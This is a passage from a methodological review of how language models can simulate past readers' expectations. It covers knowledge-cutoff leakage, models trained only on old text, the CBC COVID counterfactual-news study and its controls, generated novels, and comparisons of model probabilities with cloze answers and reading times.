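Telling a current model that the year is 2018 would be far more convenient, but it works poorly when later knowledge affects the answer indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on three models. The models gave the answer that fitted the earlier date about 82.5% of the time for facts and 70% for words whose meanings had changed, but only 19.2% for events affected by something that happened after the cutoff. With a 2018 cutoff, for instance, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because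 nobody could yet know that a pandemic would delay them. Story continuations depend on this kind of indirect knowledge, since the prompt contains no question about the twist.

Better prompt wording helps a model ignore what happened after a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On the questions about indirect effects, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% by the stricter of two measures. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events it was meant to ignore. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B had to deny that events after the cutoff had happened, and it failed about one time in ten even with the best prompt.

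A model can also give the right kind of answer while its probabilities still reflect what happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They measured each forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on those settled later, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, where heavy news coverage may make outcomes harder to suppress.

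The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could know the answer to. This suggests leaked knowledge, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

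Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining advantage, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. In the study by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, such models did much better than others on the questions about indirect effects. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues checked whether the answer changed, while Li and colleagues checked whether the forecast still leaned towards the truth. A model sample can lean the same way, and reading the continuations for anachronisms will not reveal it.

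Researchers also cannot reliably delete the knowledge from a trained model. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) reviews methods for doing so and cites a benchmark in which none made a model behave as if it had never seen the material.

### Models trained only on old text

For historical readers, the problem includes style and attitudes as well as facts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a classifier to estimate when each continuation was written. They compared these estimates with those for real passages, using a divergence measure that is zero when two distributions match. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one period example in the prompt and 0.35 with twenty. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on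 books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected texts) brought the smaller GPT-4o-mini down to 0.002. Experts were harder to fool. When shown one real passage and three generated ones, they chose the real passage as authentic 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 25% for each.

Newer models can largely match the style of a given period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 texts written between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 Astra is asked to write something from 1884, a classifier usually dates the result to within four years. But the content still reads as pastiche, with too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women. On tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue, the best model scored 71.7, on a scale where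 real answers average 90.

The alternative is a model that has never seen later text. The largest in English is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. It writes less convincingly than the commercial models, and its chat version scored only 32.9 on the same writing tasks. But talkie led the openly available models when *Chronologic* measured the probabilities they gave to authentic and wrong answers.

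This second measure matters more for work on expectations, because fifty continuations are useful only if the probabilities behind them are right. Good free writing shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer. On questions that asked for a passage of period writing, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 25% of the time. Each question came with three to seven wrong answers, so this is not far above guessing. The *Chronologic* team concludes that no model it tested yet gives a firm basis for experiments with such probabilities.

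Later information can also leak into an old training corpus through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's legislation, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text up to 1918, reports that some later material may remain after an audit. Even so, talkie can still express expectations from before the Second World War. The Decoder quotes it as calling a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", a view that a modern model would be unlikely to treat as plausible.

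Researchers should prefer talkie's base version for sampling, because a modern model judged and polished the chat version's answers during training. They can also compare talkie with the "modern twin" offered on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, which has the same architecture and used the same amount of computing but was trained on today's web. If both continue a story from 1930 about the Prince of Wales and only the twin has him become king and abdicate, as he did in 1936, hindsight is the likely reason. Other differences are harder to interpret, because talkie's corpus also covers different subjects and contains many scanning errors.

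### Remembering every page

Even a model that was not trained on a book retains the chapters in its prompt far better than a reader does. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading*, tracked the eye movements of 360 people reading newspaper articles. Half saw a question before each paragraph and read to find the answer. Everyone also read two of the articles a second time.

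When the researchers computed surprisal from only the preceding words of the paragraph, it predicted reading times in every condition, though less well for second readings and for people looking for an answer. To match the second readings, they then put an earlier copy of the paragraph in the prompt. The model could copy it, so surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times. People also read faster the second time, but they had not memorised the wording. Adding the readers' question to the prompt did not improve the predictions either, even though having a question had changed how people read. These results held across models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

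Exact repetition is an extreme case, and a clue from chapter 2 rarely returns word for word. Reading times also reflect more than expectation. Someone looking for an answer may skim a passage because it is irrelevant. The study gives good reason to check whether a long prompt distorts the continuations of a novel, but for these reasons it does not show how much.

Researchers can reveal the text one segment at a time and replace the earlier segments with a recap, as Underwood did with novels in steps of about 900 words. This keeps later chapters out of the prompt and gives the model something closer to the gist that a reader retains. The program that writes the recap must not have access to the ending, or it may keep the half-sentence about the missing body because it matters later. Running the study once with the full text and once with the recap shows how much the results depend on memory.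 If the model brings the wife back only when it has the full text, the researcher needs to ask some readers whether they remember that nobody found her.

### When readers know more than the model

Strict safeguards can leave the model with less knowledge than the reader. Someone who reads a news report today has seen yesterday's news, but a model with last year's cutoff wasn't trained on it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared ten models on text from before and after their cutoffs, and the later text had 19% to 42% more surprisal per byte. Changes in vocabulary and style probably account for part of this increase, but some of it comes from news that any reader of the time would have known, as a reader in 1955 would have known about the atomic bomb. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise when they gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprisal increased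 for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s.

The remedy is to put the missing knowledge into the prompt, such as a summary of earlier coverage for a news report, or the genre label and cover text for a novel. This information affects performance. When *Chronologic* gave GPT-5.4 the wrong source and period for each question, the model's scores fell by 6 points on filling gaps, 7 on knowledge and 14 on writing. The background must predate the text and should contain only what the intended readers would have known, so a summary of a series' earlier volumes is suitable for modelling fans but not newcomers.

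Naming the author is riskier, because the name can also help the model recall the book. A description such as "a crime writer known for unreliable narrators" gives the model much of what the author's regular readers would expect, with less risk that it will recall the plot.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same study. In a comparison of classic and recent novels, the model may have memorised the classics and have no information about the events behind the recent books. Fiction would then seem to have become less predictable, even if readers found the old and new books equally surprising.

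## Comparing real documents with ones a model wrote in their place

GPT-2 was trained before anyone had heard of COVID-19, so news coverage of the pandemic could not have influenced the text it generates from headlines about the virus. Hamilton and Piper (2022) relied on this in *The COVID That Wasn't* to explore how else the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) might have reported the first months of 2020. Their study is an early example of comparing whole documents with generated ones, and it includes a control that many later studies would benefit from.

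### News from a model that had never heard of COVID-19

Hamilton and Piper collected 5,082 articles about COVID-19 that CBC News had published online between January and May 2020. GPT-2 could already write plausible news, but its style sometimes drifted from CBC to CNN or the BBC within a single text. They therefore fine-tuned the medium-sized version on 1,368 CBC articles from before the pandemic. The tuned model then wrote a 750-token counterpart to each COVID article, using one of three prompts:

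- **Headline only:** the real article's headline and short description.
- **Static context:** the same, plus a description of COVID-19 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had on its website in May 2020.
- **Rolling context:** the same, but with the CDC's description from around the date of the real article, retrieved from a web archive.

The rolling version comes closest to what a reporter could have known on the day, while the static version uses knowledge from May for a January article. Temperatures from 0.1 to 1 made no measurable difference, so Hamilton and Piper used 0.5 throughout. They generated one counterpart per headline for each prompt, whereas Fong and colleagues generated fifty. A single counterpart is weak evidence about an individual report, but Hamilton and Piper's conclusions concern averages over thousands of pairs.

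Hamilton and Piper measured tone with VADER, a program that scores each sentence from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words, and averaged the scores over each article. They adjusted it for phrases such as "positive test", which is bad news in a pandemic. They used a second program to count the names of people, organisations and geopolitical entities, such as countries. They also looked for emotionally charged words that were unusually common in one set of articles compared with the other. Finally, they calculated "focus" by dividing the number of different names by the length of the article. The results for focus are hard to interpret, because Hamilton and Piper read a high value as concentration on a few names, while their formula gives high values to articles with many different names.

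CBC's reports were negative on balance until early March and then became increasingly positive. The generated articles followed a similar course but were less positive. Hamilton and Piper measured this gap using Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which was −0.12 with the headline-only prompt and −0.28 with the rolling context. The generated articles also named far fewer geopolitical entities (d = −0.63 with the rolling context). CBC named many in the early weeks, then fewer, moving towards the model's level. Typical words in CBC's reports included "crisis", "emergency" and "care", while those in the generated articles included "flu", "strain", "infected" and "sickened".

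Hamilton and Piper suggest that the difference in tone could reflect a "rally-around-the-flag" effect, the tendency of national media to support leaders and calm the public during a crisis. They interpret the decline in geopolitical names as an editorial shift from world politics to a local health emergency.

### Why the control period matters

A gap of −0.12 would prove little by itself, because model-written text has its own tone. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) reports that human-written news expresses more fear and disgust, and less joy, than model-written news. Without a control, a researcher could mistake this difference for gloom among the journalists.

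The same subtraction can support opposite conclusions. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 counterparts to 2,100 real news articles from the articles' summaries, then subtracted the political leaning of each real article from that of its counterpart. Most of the instruction-tuned models moved the articles to the left, GPT-4 most strongly, while base models stayed closer to the centre. Trhlik and Stenetorp attributed the gap to the models, whereas Hamilton and Piper attributed theirs to the broadcaster, and a single gap is not enough to determine which attribution is right.

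Hamilton and Piper addressed this by repeating the procedure on 5,077 randomly chosen CBC articles from 2010 to 2019, using the headline-only prompt. The model's articles were slightly more positive than CBC's (d = 0.06), and the two distributions of tone overlapped by 97.7%. A general negative bias in GPT-2 therefore cannot explain why its articles were more negative than CBC's during the pandemic.

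The comparison amounts to a difference between two differences:

- gap before = model's average tone − CBC's average tone, for the older articles
- gap during = model's average tone − CBC's average tone, for the COVID articles
- change = gap during − gap before = −0.12 − 0.06 = −0.18

If the model shifts the tone of everything it writes by the same amount, that shift is in both gaps and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The cancellation is approximate because each d is measured in standard deviations of its own data. With about 5,000 pairs in each period, the standard error of the change is roughly 0.03 if the articles are independent, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is still small, since a d of −0.12 corresponds to two distributions that overlap by about 95%.

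The larger figures lack a matching control. The rolling prompts contained a CDC text about a disease, which might make any article that follows it more negative, and the control prompts had nothing similar. A fair control would place a similar official text above the older headlines. *The COVID That Wasn't* gives no pre-pandemic figure for geopolitical names, which show the largest gap. Some of that gap may reflect how GPT-2 usually writes, and some may come from length, since shorter articles have room for fewer names. The generated articles stopped at 750 tokens, or roughly 560 words, while the CBC articles used for tuning averaged 660 words.

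The cancellation also fails if the model's own slant depends on the subject. The control articles covered every kind of news, while the pandemic articles all concerned one disease. If GPT-2 writes more negatively about disease than about other news, that bias remains in the −0.18. CBC's reports on earlier outbreaks, such as the 2009 swine flu or Ebola in 2014, would make a better control. If the model is more negative than CBC about those outbreaks too, the gap has little to do with editorial decisions in 2020.

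The control articles should also be new to the model. Hamilton and Piper report a final training loss of 0.10, which means that the tuned model had nearly memorized its tuning articles, giving each next token a probability of about 90% on average. The control articles came from years that overlap with those of the tuning articles, and Hamilton and Piper report no check for articles that appear in both sets. Any duplicates would make the pre-pandemic gap look smaller than it was. There were probably few, given how much CBC publishes in a decade, but they are easy to exclude.

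Other changes between the periods can also produce a false result. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum had changed far less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The embedding measure responded to length. When Liu and Shu cut the same long comments to 10 words and to 150 words, average similarity differed by eight times the effect Liu had reported.

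They then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. The replacements contained no information about politics or dates, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. A study of news can run the same check by replacing each pandemic article with an older one of similar length, and any gap that remains is due to length.

### Editorial choice or ignorance

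Even if the change of −0.18 is free of such errors, it could still reflect information GPT-2 lacked. Hamilton and Piper acknowledge that the model routinely treated COVID-19 as a flu, and that this probably accounts for most of the differences between the two sets of articles. One generated report mentions an "avian coronavirus" and describes a Toronto appliance plant grounding Air Canada's flights.

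CBC's coverage could seem more positive than GPT-2's text even if CBC had no wish to reassure the public. A report on a new wage subsidy, or on neighbours delivering groceries, is positive because the event itself is. GPT-2 was not trained on news of such measures in a pandemic, so it may have produced text about infections and deaths instead, as in older stories about flu. VADER, which measured tone, could add to the difference because it counts "care" and "support" as positive words. Both were typical of CBC's reports, but articles that mentioned "long-term care" in the spring of 2020 usually reported bad news.

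In *Counterfactual Thinking*, a thesis that reprints the study, Hamilton (2023) observes that GPT-2 predicted CBC's coverage fairly well until lockdowns began in Canada. He takes this as a sign that CBC adjusted its editorial policy. But the lockdowns were also when events differed most from anything in GPT-2's training data, so its predictions would have become less accurate then even if CBC had not changed its policy.

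The rolling context partly tests whether missing facts caused the gap. If they did, supplying facts should have narrowed it, but it widened from −0.12 to −0.28. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it's not decisive, because the CDC's text described a disease and not the closures and relief payments that filled the news, and its clinical language may have steered the model towards medical stories.

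A cleaner design gives both versions the same facts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) has a language model rewrite chief executives' presentations to investors, telling it to keep the financial figures and change only the tone. For the CBC study, a program could extract a list of facts from each article and have the model write a report from that list. Any remaining differences between the two would be in wording and emphasis. However, this design would miss any slant in the article's choice of facts.

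Prompting the model with headlines written by CBC's editors hides some of the slant in CBC's coverage. An upbeat headline makes the generated article more upbeat too, so the comparison captures only what the body of the real article adds. Hamilton and Piper note that the headlines became more positive over time, so their method may understate how far CBC's coverage as a whole moved. Neutral headlines written by someone outside CBC would keep the broadcaster's choices out of the prompt.

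### Novels that nobody wrote

News articles are short and formulaic. Wilkens instead used fiction to test whether generated chapters resemble the work of a whole group of novelists. The study compared 3,800 generated opening chapters with contemporary novels in English, including science fiction, mysteries and 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes.

Five models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, wrote 1,500 of these from a single instruction to write the first chapter of a novel in a given genre. GPT-5 wrote the other 2,300 from a detailed prompt to act as an expert novelist, plan the whole book first and avoid clichés. The prompt also included a short biography of an imaginary author. Wilkens had GPT-5 base each biography on a real novelist but change the details. The one modelled on Ian McEwan, for example, describes a writer born in Portsmouth in 1950 who grew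 up abroad in a military family.

Wilkens computed an embedding for every text and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of texts. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows the results for GPT-5. Its last column is calculated from Wilkens's averages.

| Genre | Prompt | Generated chapters with one another | Human novels with one another | Generated chapters with human novels | Squared distance between centres |
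|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-listed | Simple | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.525 | 0.27 |
| Prize-listed | Detailed | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.541 | 0.13 |
| Science fiction | Simple | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.511 | 0.30 |
| Science fiction | Detailed | 0.601 | 0.653 | 0.554 | 0.15 |
| Mystery | Simple | 0.657 | 0.647 | 0.486 | 0.33 |
| Mystery | Detailed | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.564 | 0.13 |

Even with the detailed prompt, the generated chapters are much less similar to human novels than human novels are to one another, so they are an imperfect stand-in. They do resemble their own genre most. The prize-style chapters were closer to prize-listed novels (0.541) than to mysteries (0.500) or romances (0.467).

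The detailed prompt seems to bring prize-style chapters only a little closer to the human novels, from 0.525 to 0.541. But average similarity mixes two things, how far apart the groups are and how tightly each one clusters. As Liu and Shu show, the average similarity within a large group is practically the squared length of the group's average embedding. The squared distance between the centres of two groups is therefore

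similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them.

For prize-style chapters, the squared distance is 0.682 + 0.635 − 2 × 0.525 = 0.27 with the simple prompt and 0.13 with the detailed one. The detailed prompt halved the squared distance for prize-listed novels and science fiction, and cut it by more than half for mysteries.

Wilkens also concludes that the chapters from detailed prompts are more varied than human novels, which is surprising given how uniform other studies have found generated text to be. His method of computing embeddings may explain the result. Each generated chapter fitted into one segment, but he split each human novel into segments of up to 32,000 tokens and averaged their embeddings. Averaging evens out the peculiarities of single segments, which makes books look more alike. Suppose that each novel has four segments, that segments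 from different novels have a similarity of 0.58, and that segments of the same novel have a similarity of 0.88. The squared length of a novel's average embedding is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.88 = 0.91, and the similarity between two novels rises to 0.58/0.91 = 0.64. This increase of about 0.06 is as large as the whole difference between the generated chapters and the prize-listed novels.

Wilkens checked that the openings of human novels resemble the complete books, but this does not show that openings vary as little as complete books do. Comparing generated openings with human openings would settle the matter. The difference between the two prompts is better supported, because both involve single chapters. Chapters from the simple prompts were less varied even though they were generally shorter, which would tend to make them look more varied if length affects this embedding model as it did most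 of those that Liu and Shu tested.

Much of the variety under the detailed prompt came from the biographies. Chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the prize-style chapters overall. Wilkens used 233 biographies for this genre, so the researcher's choice of imaginary authors largely determined how varied the sample was. Varying the authors is reasonable for imitating a population of writers, but the resulting variety would be a misleading measure of one reader's uncertainty, since a reader who opens a novel knows, or can look up, who wrote it.

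For 1,200 of the prize-style chapters, the prompt also told GPT-5 to write as if it were a particular year between 2005 and 2016. The other 200 had no such instruction. The instruction made no measurable difference to average similarity, which was 0.580 among the dated chapters, 0.581 among the undated ones and 0.580 between the two groups.

This null result is weaker evidence against such prompts than it seems, because human fiction hardly changed over the period either. When Wilkens split the prize-listed novels at 2011, the average similarities within the two halves differed by only 0.001, and the similarity between the halves differed by 0.004. Even a model that imitated each year perfectly would have shown almost no change on this measure. A fair test needs years further apart, or a measure that picks up smaller changes, such as which technologies the characters use. GPT-4o's failure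 to match prose from 1905 to 1914 is stronger evidence against such prompts.

### From what could have been written to what people expected

Generated documents of this kind estimate what a writer or an institution might have produced. GPT-2's articles are guesses at what a CBC reporter could have written under a given headline if COVID-19 had resembled earlier outbreaks. Wilkens hopes eventually to ask what science fiction would have been without Ursula Le Guin, which is also a question about writers. Readers' expectations are a separate matter, and neither study involved asking readers about them.

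Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they describe their results. In McGill University's *What AI-generated COVID news tells us that journalists don't* (2022), a press statement about the study, Piper called CBC's coverage "more positive than expected given that it was a major health crisis". The study had measured only how the coverage differed from GPT-2's output. Someone who read CBC every day would have known its tone by April and expected it to continue. GPT-2 did not change between January and May, so its output could still differ from the coverage long after such a reader had stopped being surprised.

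Hamilton and Piper suggest that models could be used to study what the public expects, and that GPT-2's references to flu might mirror how laypeople thought about COVID-19. If so, this error makes the generated articles a good guide to what CBC's audience had in mind, though a poor one to what CBC could have written. A survey in January 2020 could have tested this, but a survey now could not, because people know what happened.

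*Executives vs. Chatbots* (Bai, Boyson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring what an audience expects. It covers company earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and then answer questions from financial analysts. The researchers gave ChatGPT a summary of the presentation, the earlier questions with summarised answers, and the next question, and told it to answer as a top executive would. For 104,932 calls between 2004 and 2020, they measured how far the real answers differed in meaning from the generated ones. They treated the difference as a measure of new information, on the assumption that a model can produce whatever listeners could already have worked out.

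*Executives vs. Chatbots* then compared this difference with what investors and analysts did. Its published abstract reports that the difference strongly predicted abnormal stock returns and the number of forecasts that analysts revised after the call. The difference from generated text was therefore related to how a real audience behaved, which neither the CBC study nor Wilkens's experiment can show.

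A reaction still does not show what people expected. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the executive lists monthly changes in shipping figures, while ChatGPT says repeatedly that the company is very focused on the matter. Analysts surely expected figures, even if they did not know which ones. The measure may partly separate specific answers from vague ones, and investors may respond to specific answers whether or not they are surprising. To tell whether investors respond to surprise or specificity, researchers would need to ask some analysts, before the executive answers, what they expect to hear.

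## How well models match people guessing the next word

Researchers routinely ask people what they expect to come next when the answer is a single word. In the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, participants read an unfinished sentence and each supply the next word. Researchers can compare the resulting cloze probabilities directly with a language model's probabilities, without using embeddings or automatic ratings.

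### Guesses about bees

Jacobs and Grobol made this comparison in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), using answers that Jonathan Peelle and colleagues published in 2020. The table shows the five most common human answers for one of the sentences, "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", next to the five most probable continuations from three models. Pythia is a family of open base models that differ in their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The GPT-2 answers come from *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024).

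| Rank | People | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Pythia, 160 million parameters | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | swarm | swarm | bee |
| 2 | swarm | bee | bee | swarm |
| 3 | bee | h (perhaps "hive") | new | hive |
| 4 | nest | was (perhaps "wasp") | pest | black |
| 5 | wasp | colony | h (perhaps "hive") | bad |

The lists overlap considerably, but "hive", the most common human answer, ranks third at best in the models' lists. "New", "black" and "bad" reflect a difference in the task. Most human answers finish the sentence, whereas a language model predicts the next word of running text, where "a new" could be followed by "nest".

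The full set has 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 human answers each. The best Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.49 with the cloze probabilities, which accounts for about a quarter of their variation.

A correlation also doesn't measure scale. A model that gave every word a third of its human share would still have a correlation of 1. The scale was wrong in this case too. Words that three in four people had chosen received a probability of only about 0.25 on average, so such a word would appear about 12 times in fifty draws from the model, compared with 37 or 38 times in fifty people's answers. Chance cannot explain the gap, since with 100 answers a share of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The model's true average may be even lower, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first fragment of each word. The whole probability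 of "h" therefore goes to "hive", although "h" could also begin "hornet".

Words like "new" take up some of the missing probability. To allow for this, Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to sum to one over the words people had given. Most answers still received too little, while the most popular ones may have received slightly too much. Since the model's probabilities and people's now both sum to one for each sentence, the remaining error must lie in how the model divides probability among sensible answers. The earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues found a similar problem with the order of the answers. The 160-million-parameter Pythia ranked people's top answer first only 28% of the time.

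### Larger and newer models

Larger Pythia models matched the human answers better, but with diminishing returns. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.45 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia on the same sentences. Jacobs and Grobol's best model, almost 18 times as large, reached 0.485.

Jacobs and Grobol think larger models do better because they rely less on which words often occur together and more on meaning. Their evidence for the first part is reasonable. The probabilities of a 70-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.57 with counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia, compared with 0.44 for the largest model and 0.18 for the human answers. Their evidence about meaning is weak. They compared each word's 20 closest neighbours among the human answers with its 20 closest among a model's answers, and the overlap was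 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for a model 40 times its size.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results do not show how well a current base model would do. Anyone who repeats the test with one should first check for memorisation. The sentences were probably not in Pythia's training data, but Peelle's answers have been public since 2020, so a newer model may have been trained on the percentages it is supposed to predict.

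### Reading times

Psychologists mostly want next-word probabilities in order to explain reading. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word is harder to process the less predictable it is:

d(w | c) = −a log p(w | c) + b(c),

where d is the difficulty of word w after context c, a is a positive constant, and b depends only on the context. Researchers usually take reading time as the measure of difficulty.

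The logarithm makes differences between small probabilities important. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) that a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should help a reader as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.99. Forty cloze answers are too few to tell 0.0001 from 0.0099, because probably nobody supplies the word in either case.

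Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared cloze data with GPT-2's surprisal on English sentences and short passages that had both cloze answers and reading times. GPT-2 predicted all four eye-tracking measures better. Neither predictor was significantly better on the two measures from experiments in which readers pressed a key for each word. Hofmann, Remus and colleagues had already found an advantage for language models in *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability* (2022), using English and German eye-tracking data. Even a model that only counted three-word sequences correlated better with the eye movements than cloze probability did. Nair and Oh cite a 2024 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues as an exception to this pattern.

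Nair and Oh then tested three explanations for GPT-2's advantage. For each, they removed one ability from the model and checked whether it still predicted reading just as well.

Language models can give finer-grained probabilities than cloze data. Cloze probabilities rest on 40 to 90 answers per word, and every word that nobody supplies gets the same value. When Nair and Oh drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and counted them in the same way, GPT-2's advantage over the cloze data disappeared.

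GPT-2 also distinguishes between words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", whereas a reader who expects one may be equally ready for the other. Nair and Oh removed these distinctions by sorting the vocabulary into 80 clusters and giving each word the total probability of its cluster. Finally, GPT-2 gives usable probabilities to rare words, which people seldom produce in a cloze task but do encounter when reading. To remove this difference, they set the probability of every token below a certain frequency to zero, apart from a small correction. Both changes significantly worsened the fit to reading times.

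The resolution explanation has the strongest support, because its test closely imitates a cloze study. The test of similar words was much cruder. It sorted some 50,000 tokens into 80 clusters, an average of over 600 per cluster, so each cluster merged far more than synonyms. Nair and Oh also leave open whether readers' expectations are as finely graded as GPT-2's probabilities, which may predict reading times for some other reason.

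Counting how many of fifty sampled continuations contain a particular word discards the small differences in probability that made GPT-2 useful. When a study needs the probability of a single word, it is better to take it directly from the model.

### Why larger models fit reading times worse

At first, language models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better, but the trend later reversed, as Michaelov and Levy recount in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the fit peaked after about two billion tokens of training and then declined. Models much larger than the smallest GPT-2 also tended to fit worse. One suspicion was that the larger models had memorised the test passages. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) tested this with models whose training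 data excluded those passages, and the decline remained.

Michaelov and Levy suggest that reading speed depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Readers look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds on average when they first reach it, and preparing the next eye movement takes at least 110 to 150 milliseconds of that time. Readers must therefore often commit to moving on before they have fully worked out how the preceding words fit together. A large model uses the whole context for every prediction, so it gives high probabilities to rare words that still slow people down.

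To test this, Michaelov and Levy computed the statistics from text collections of up to trillions of tokens. The frequencies of single words and pairs correlated best with eye movements, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. They also followed the Pythia models through training and found that the models usually fit reading times best when their probabilities most resembled the statistics for pairs or triplets of words. This result is only suggestive, because any two curves that rise and fall at about the same time will correlate, whatever the cause.

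Fit does not always decline as models grow, either. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), larger models mostly fitted Chinese reading times better, up to 1.4 billion parameters. For the first fixation on a word in one corpus, the gain from adding surprisal rose from 194 units of log-likelihood with a 14-million-parameter model to 676 with the largest. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports both patterns in people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Larger models fitted the ratings better for metaphors from synthetic datasets and worse for those from existing texts.

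### Choosing a model for a particular human response

A participant in a cloze task has time to consider the meaning of the whole sentence before producing a word, whereas a reader only has to recognise a word that is already there, in a fraction of a second. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that this is why larger models fit cloze answers better but English reading times worse. So no single model is the best stand-in for "the reader". A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 may be best for predicting where readers slow down, while a larger base model is better for predicting what they would answer if stopped and asked. Someone who pauses at the end of a chapter to consider what will happen is probably closer to the cloze task, but nobody can infer from single words how well a model predicts whole chapters.

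Some expectations do not favour any particular word. After reading that Mary is a surprising person, people find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel. The difference usually appears at the end of the sentence, and not every study found it significant. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested nine Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters on such sentences. The word "surprising" made unusual tools more probable, but on average every model still gave the usual tool a higher probability. Liu and colleagues point out that there are countless odd things to dig with, so no single one is likely to become more probable than a shovel.

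When the models completed the sentences themselves, however, their answers were more varied and less typical after "surprising". Sampling thus picked up an expectation that the probability of "fork" could not show, like that of a reader who is sure a twist is coming but doesn't know what it will be.

### What post-training does to the fit

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far of base and post-trained models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and computed the probability that each model gave to every response. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, but the average difference was small (Cohen's d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to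 reason at length).

However, the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. It was widest in experiments on reasoning and on language. A newer chatbot is therefore not automatically a better stand-in for people, and a study that has always used the latest one may have become less accurate over time.

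These averages cover tasks that have little to do with following a story, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Binz and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models also predicted reading times better than instruction-tuned ones. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, instruction tuning mostly worsened the fit to novelty ratings too, although the tuned Llama models did better than their base versions on metaphors from existing texts.

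Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answer matched people's responses less often after post-training than before. Putting too much probability on that answer therefore does not fully explain the poorer fit of post-trained models, and raising the temperature would not fully repair it. Describing the participant in the prompt also made little difference: details such as age, nationality and education changed the fit to individual responses by at most 0.02 in either direction.

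Further training on human responses can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model trained on part of the collection, did better than its base model on tasks outside its training data (d = 0.28).

### Whether anything could refute surprisal theory

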